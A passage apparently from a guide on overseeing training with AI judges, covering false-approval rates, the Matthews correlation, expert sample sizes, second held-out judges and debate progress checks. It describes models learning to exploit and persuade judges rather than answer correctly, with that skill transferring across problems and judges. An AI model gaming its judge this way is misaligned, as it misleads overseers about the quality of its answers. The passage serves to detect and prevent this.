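From the labels, the team can track false approvals and how well the judge still separates right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Let $t$ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If $p$ is the share of all answers that are right and $q$ the share that the judge accepts, the coefficient equals

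$$(t - f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

In the earlier example, the false approval rate rose from 30% to 60%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 60% and judges still accepted 90% of them. The coefficient therefore fell from 0.62 to 0.35.

Small samples can miss such changes. Experts would need about 160 wrong answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approvals from 30% to 45%. If 40% of answers are wrong, they would have to check about 400 answers from each version to find that many.

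Between expert checks, the team can use a second judge that plays no part in training. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's fall, the model has probably begun to exploit the training judge. For tasks without reference answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model as the second judge. It may still make the same mistakes as the first, and Zhou reports that the errors transfer between judges and don't depend on one judge's internals. Giving the second judge information the first lacks, such as the patient's full record, would make their mistakes less similar. The team also shouldn't repeatedly use the second judge's scores to choose between versions of the model, because this gradually selects for answers that fool both judges.

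In debate training, the solver and critic may improve at the same pace, so a steady win rate doesn't show that learning has stopped. Kenton and colleagues instead matched each role against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, and saw little further progress after about 40% of training.

The team should also look for training questions that reward exploiting the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics, so even a few exploitable questions could affect many of the model's answers. If expert labels show a decline, the team should return to the last version that passed, remove those questions or change the judge, and have experts check the retrained model on new outputs.
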